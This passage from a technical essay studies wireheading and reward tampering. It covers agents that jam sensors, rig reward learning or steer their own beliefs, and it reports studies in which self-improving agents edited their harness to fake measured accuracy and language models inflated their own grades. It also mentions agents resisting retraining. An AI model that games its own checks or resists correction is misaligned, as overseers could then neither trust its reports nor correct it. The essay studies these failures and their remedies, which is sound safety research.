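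The other remedy is a *belief-based reward*, which scores what the agent believes about the state. An agent that remembers taping its lens still believes the goal area is empty, so it earns nothing for the fakes. The remedy works under three conditions:

- The agent's observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. In the grid they do, because the first views are honest and a fifth fake clears the lens.
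- The reward program must read the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A program that went on reading the numbers in the old way would then reward the opposite behaviour.
- The agent must evaluate its future with its present model and assume that it will keep acting on that model. Otherwise it may try to stop its designers from retraining the model.

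The second condition brings back the problem of the encoder, since somebody has to know which numbers mean "diamond".

### Can an agent steer its own beliefs?

An agent with several candidate encoders could also tamper with the probabilities it assigns to them. In example A, the best plan is worth 10 under encoder 1 (shadow) but only 5 under encoder 2 (hole), so a robot that could convince itself that encoder 1 is correct would expect a higher score.

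Bayes' rule prevents this if the robot uses correct likelihoods. Let q_i be the probability of encoder *i*, and P(o | i, a) the probability of observation *o* if encoder *i* is correct and the robot takes action *a*. The robot expects *o* with probability P(o | a) = Σ q_j P(o | j, a). Once it has seen *o*, its new probability for encoder *i* is q_i P(o | i, a) / P(o | a). The average of this new probability over all observations is

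Σ P(o | a) × q_i P(o | i, a) / P(o | a) = q_i Σ P(o | i, a) = q_i

where the sums run over observations, whose probabilities add up to one. The answer is the same for every action, including taping over the lens. The robot can choose how much it learns, but it can't choose which way its beliefs will move on average.

The derivation fails if the likelihoods leave out the robot's interference. Suppose the robot gives encoder 1 a probability of 0.7 and has a second sensor that identifies the patch correctly 90% of the time. The robot can use this sensor normally or jam it so that it always prints "shadow".

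| How the robot updates | Probability of encoder 1 after jamming | Predicted value of jamming | Predicted value of an honest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for the jamming | 0.70 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Ignores the jamming | 0.95 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

The first robot knows that a jammed sensor also prints "shadow" over holes, so it learns nothing by jamming and prefers to take an honest reading. The second knows that jamming will produce the word "shadow" but will still treat that word as an honest reading, so it jams the sensor and crosses, a plan worth only 7 by its original beliefs. An image encoder that takes only pictures as input can cause the same mistake, because it has no record that the robot put up one of those pictures itself.

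*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes how an agent that learns its utility function from rewards can fail by altering its reward sensor. For example, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report 1. That report rules out the first hypothesis, so the agent expects to become certain that losing was good.

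Their remedy allows an action only if the agent would afterwards predict rewards with the same probabilities that its hypotheses imply. Under this restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers a neutral position worth 0. The same restriction would stop the robot from jamming its sensor, because the two encoders together predict "shadow" 66% of the time, while a jammed sensor prints it every time.

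In a small test, an agent could move to any of 20 states, each with its own setting of the reward sensor. A reward maximizer always chose a setting that reported the highest reward. Under most parameter values, the restricted agent could choose only states with an honest sensor. The theory covers a single action and a single reward, and the restriction can't prevent all sensor tampering. If both encoders had a probability of 0.5, an inverted sensor would print "shadow" as often as an honest one, as in example B, so the robot could invert the sensor without breaking the rule.

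### Learning that the agent can rig

The general theory comes from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of plan can change what it expects to learn on average, and *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that it can't change. They study agents that learn a reward function, but the definitions also apply to an agent that learns which encoder is correct.

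In the researchers' example, a child becomes a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent says. They turned this into a grid in which an agent can take money, worth 10 points if "banker" is the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if "doctor" is right. Each move loses 0.1 points. The standard agent treats both careers as equally likely until it hears an answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The researchers compared it with an agent that follows what the mother would say if asked, and they counted that answer as correct.

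| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with equal odds | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second row, it knows that any answer would commit it to the less rewarding career, so it avoids asking. A rigging agent will even accept a guaranteed loss. In a one-question version of the first case, it would still ask the mother if doing so took away an extra point whichever career was right, because it would score 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1.

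A delivery robot could behave the same way if its software adopted whichever encoder an operator recommended. It would call the operator who usually says "shadow", and would stop calling if every operator usually said "hole".

Holding the average fixed doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that learns from a coin flip whether to play white or black and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

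One proposed remedy is to define the reward counterfactually. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it is instead told to maximize the reward that somebody *would have* written had the agent stayed switched off. For a robot, the equivalent would be to use the encoder its engineers would have chosen if it had never touched the camera.

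This means predicting a world that never happened, but the Bayesian alternative requires the designer to supply the likelihoods. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn them from data if it never observes the quantity it is inferring. For a robot with an arm, they would include the probability of every picture after every way of interfering with the camera.

### Does maxmin remove the motive?

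The proof that beliefs can't drift on average applies to each distribution in a credal set separately, but not to the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an event. Dilation can lower this minimum no matter what the sensor prints, as in example B.

As with giving something up to avoid looking, this matters if the robot makes a new choice after each reading. A robot that can alter its own inputs could cover the lens or erase the reading before it reaches the planner. The robot gains nothing from a falsely favorable reading and would prefer no reading, so maxmin gives it a motive to destroy evidence in this case.

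A maxmin robot that sticks to a complete plan doesn't have this motive, because it can plan to ignore the picture. But it may also have no reason to protect the evidence. In example A, if it considers every probability possible, it would destroy the equipment for a perfect test to save a hundredth of a point, because the test doesn't raise its guarantee.

Maxmin can also strengthen the robot's incentive to steer. Suppose the robot drops any encoder that assigned the latest reading less than a fifth of the probability that the best encoder assigned it. With the 90% sensor, the robot drops encoder 2 after reading "shadow", since 0.1 / 0.9 is about 0.11. If the robot ignores its own jamming and scores plans using only the encoders that will remain afterwards, jamming raises its guarantee from 5 to 10. The averaging robot gained only 1.5 points by jamming instead of checking honestly.

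Both robots lose this motive if they score plans with their current beliefs. Jamming and then crossing is worth 7 under the averaging robot's current probabilities and has a guarantee of 0 over the maxmin robot's current set. The averaging robot still has a reason to learn, because the honest check remains worth 8. Scoring with current beliefs therefore prevents steering here, and this safeguard can be used with either rule.

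### When any signal could be false

An agent that does not want to deceive itself may still be unable to tell which signals are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduces the *corrupt reward MDP* to model this problem. The agent knows which state it is in. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the reward the agent observes may differ from it, depending on the state and the true reward. The observed reward acts as an encoder for how good a state is. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum.

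They prove that if every corruption is possible, every plan has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a state with true reward *r* has true reward 1 − *r* instead, and the corruption is changed so that the observations stay the same. A plan therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If it earns G over *t* steps in the first, it earns *t* − G in the mirror.

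Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any plan can earn in the first world. The plan earns G there, so its regret is M − G. The best total in the mirror is t − m, so the plan's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The result follows if we start from the world with the largest M − m, since that gap is the largest regret any plan can have.

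If totals in that world range from 10 to 90, for example, the worst plan has a regret of 80 and no plan can guarantee a regret below 40. The house robot can't guarantee a lower regret by baking cakes and staying out of the shower, because the reward for cakes could be the false one.

Suppose instead that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent can still do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one it judges best from its prior and observations. But it would observe the same rewards in a world where that state is nearly worthless and the state that looked worst is the best, and such a world needs only two corrupt states. With ten states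 open to corruption, the agent's regret can approach 0.9 per step. Further visits don't help because the observed reward in each state never changes.

This is a worst case over all permitted worlds. A Bayesian agent that considers such a swap unlikely still does well on average by its own prior. The theorem doesn't settle the usual dispute between averaging and maxmin, but it does show that correct updating, which prevents steering, can't make up for missing evidence.

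### Cross-checks and random choice

The agent does much better if it can learn about a state without being in it, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call *decoupled feedback*. The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent sees. If an ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, then both readings could be right, the first could be wrong, or the second could be wrong. If the agent can check both rewards from both states and gets the same two answers each time, both readings must be right. In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can check each state's reward either from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2*k* states when at most *k* are corrupt. The average regret of the Bayesian agent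 then falls to zero over time.

The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is judging. This is reasonable for a shower that short-circuits a sensor, but less reasonable for a wrong encoder, because the robot carries the encoder with it and the same error can occur from every viewpoint.

*Quantilisation* needs no extra evidence. Instead of taking the option that looks best, the agent picks at random from all those that look good enough. Suppose *k* of *n* states are corrupt, and the agent picks among states with an observed reward of at least δ. If rewards are plentiful enough that at least (1 − δ)n states qualify, the agent's average true reward is at least

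δ × (1 − k / ((1 − δ)n))

even if every corrupt state qualifies and is worth nothing. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/n). If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. Goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and all others had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard learning algorithm, and its softmax version favours actions with higher estimated value but doesn't always take the highest.

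| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilisation did far better on average, though its results varied widely between runs. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, but that was the worst of the three thresholds when there were only one or two goal tiles. Those grids have fewer good tiles than the formula assumes.

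Quantilisation would help with encoder errors if an encoder overrated only a few odd plans among many good ones. If an error causes one of 100 good-looking routes to be overrated, a robot that picks among them at random has only a 1% chance of picking that route. But an encoder that mistakes holes for shadows overrates every route that crosses a hole, so the assumption that errors are rare fails.

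### Trained agents that tamper

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined agents that could alter their own measurements. They address what an agent should maximize and how it should learn, and are only indirectly relevant to how it should rank plans. None of them gave an agent several encoders or compared averaging with maxmin.

The evidence closest to practical use comes from agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the code that runs a language model, scores the results and carries them forward. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined edits that broke the integrity of this process, such as two lines that replaced a measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0. At least one such edit was found in 84.6% of iterations for the system ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for DGM, 29.6% for ScientistOne and 18.3% for AFlow.

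A language model made these findings. In a test with planted edits, it found about 75% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. The category also covers breaches other than false measurements, such as access to forbidden data, and applies regardless of the agent's intent. The rates therefore show that self-modifying agents often damage their own measurements or records, but not that they meant to deceive anyone.

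An agent can also fail to learn its task when tampering isn't the best plan. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents earned a task reward plus a bonus for relieving artificial "needs", and some had a button that reset the needs directly. The bonus could not exceed 0.75 per episode, and every layout checked had a way to finish the task that earned more than that in total. Agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it.

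The best plan pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal. The trained agents never learned to do this and behaved almost randomly. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a bonus designed by an automated search, from 20 successful runs out of 20 to 4 out of 20 once the agent could reset without penalty. An exact planner would have completed Metoyer's task, so a sound way of ranking plans doesn't protect an agent whose training never finds the good ones.

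*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested the effect of separating a measurement from the reward. Africa and Ting trained two small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' measured quality stayed near 0.05. A model rewarded by an outside measure reached a quality of about 0.20.

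In a third condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grade had no effect on the reward. On summaries, the gap between grade and quality fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. On arithmetic and judging film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was close to zero or negative. The models therefore overrated their summaries even when high grades earned no reward, just as an encoder can be wrong without tampering.
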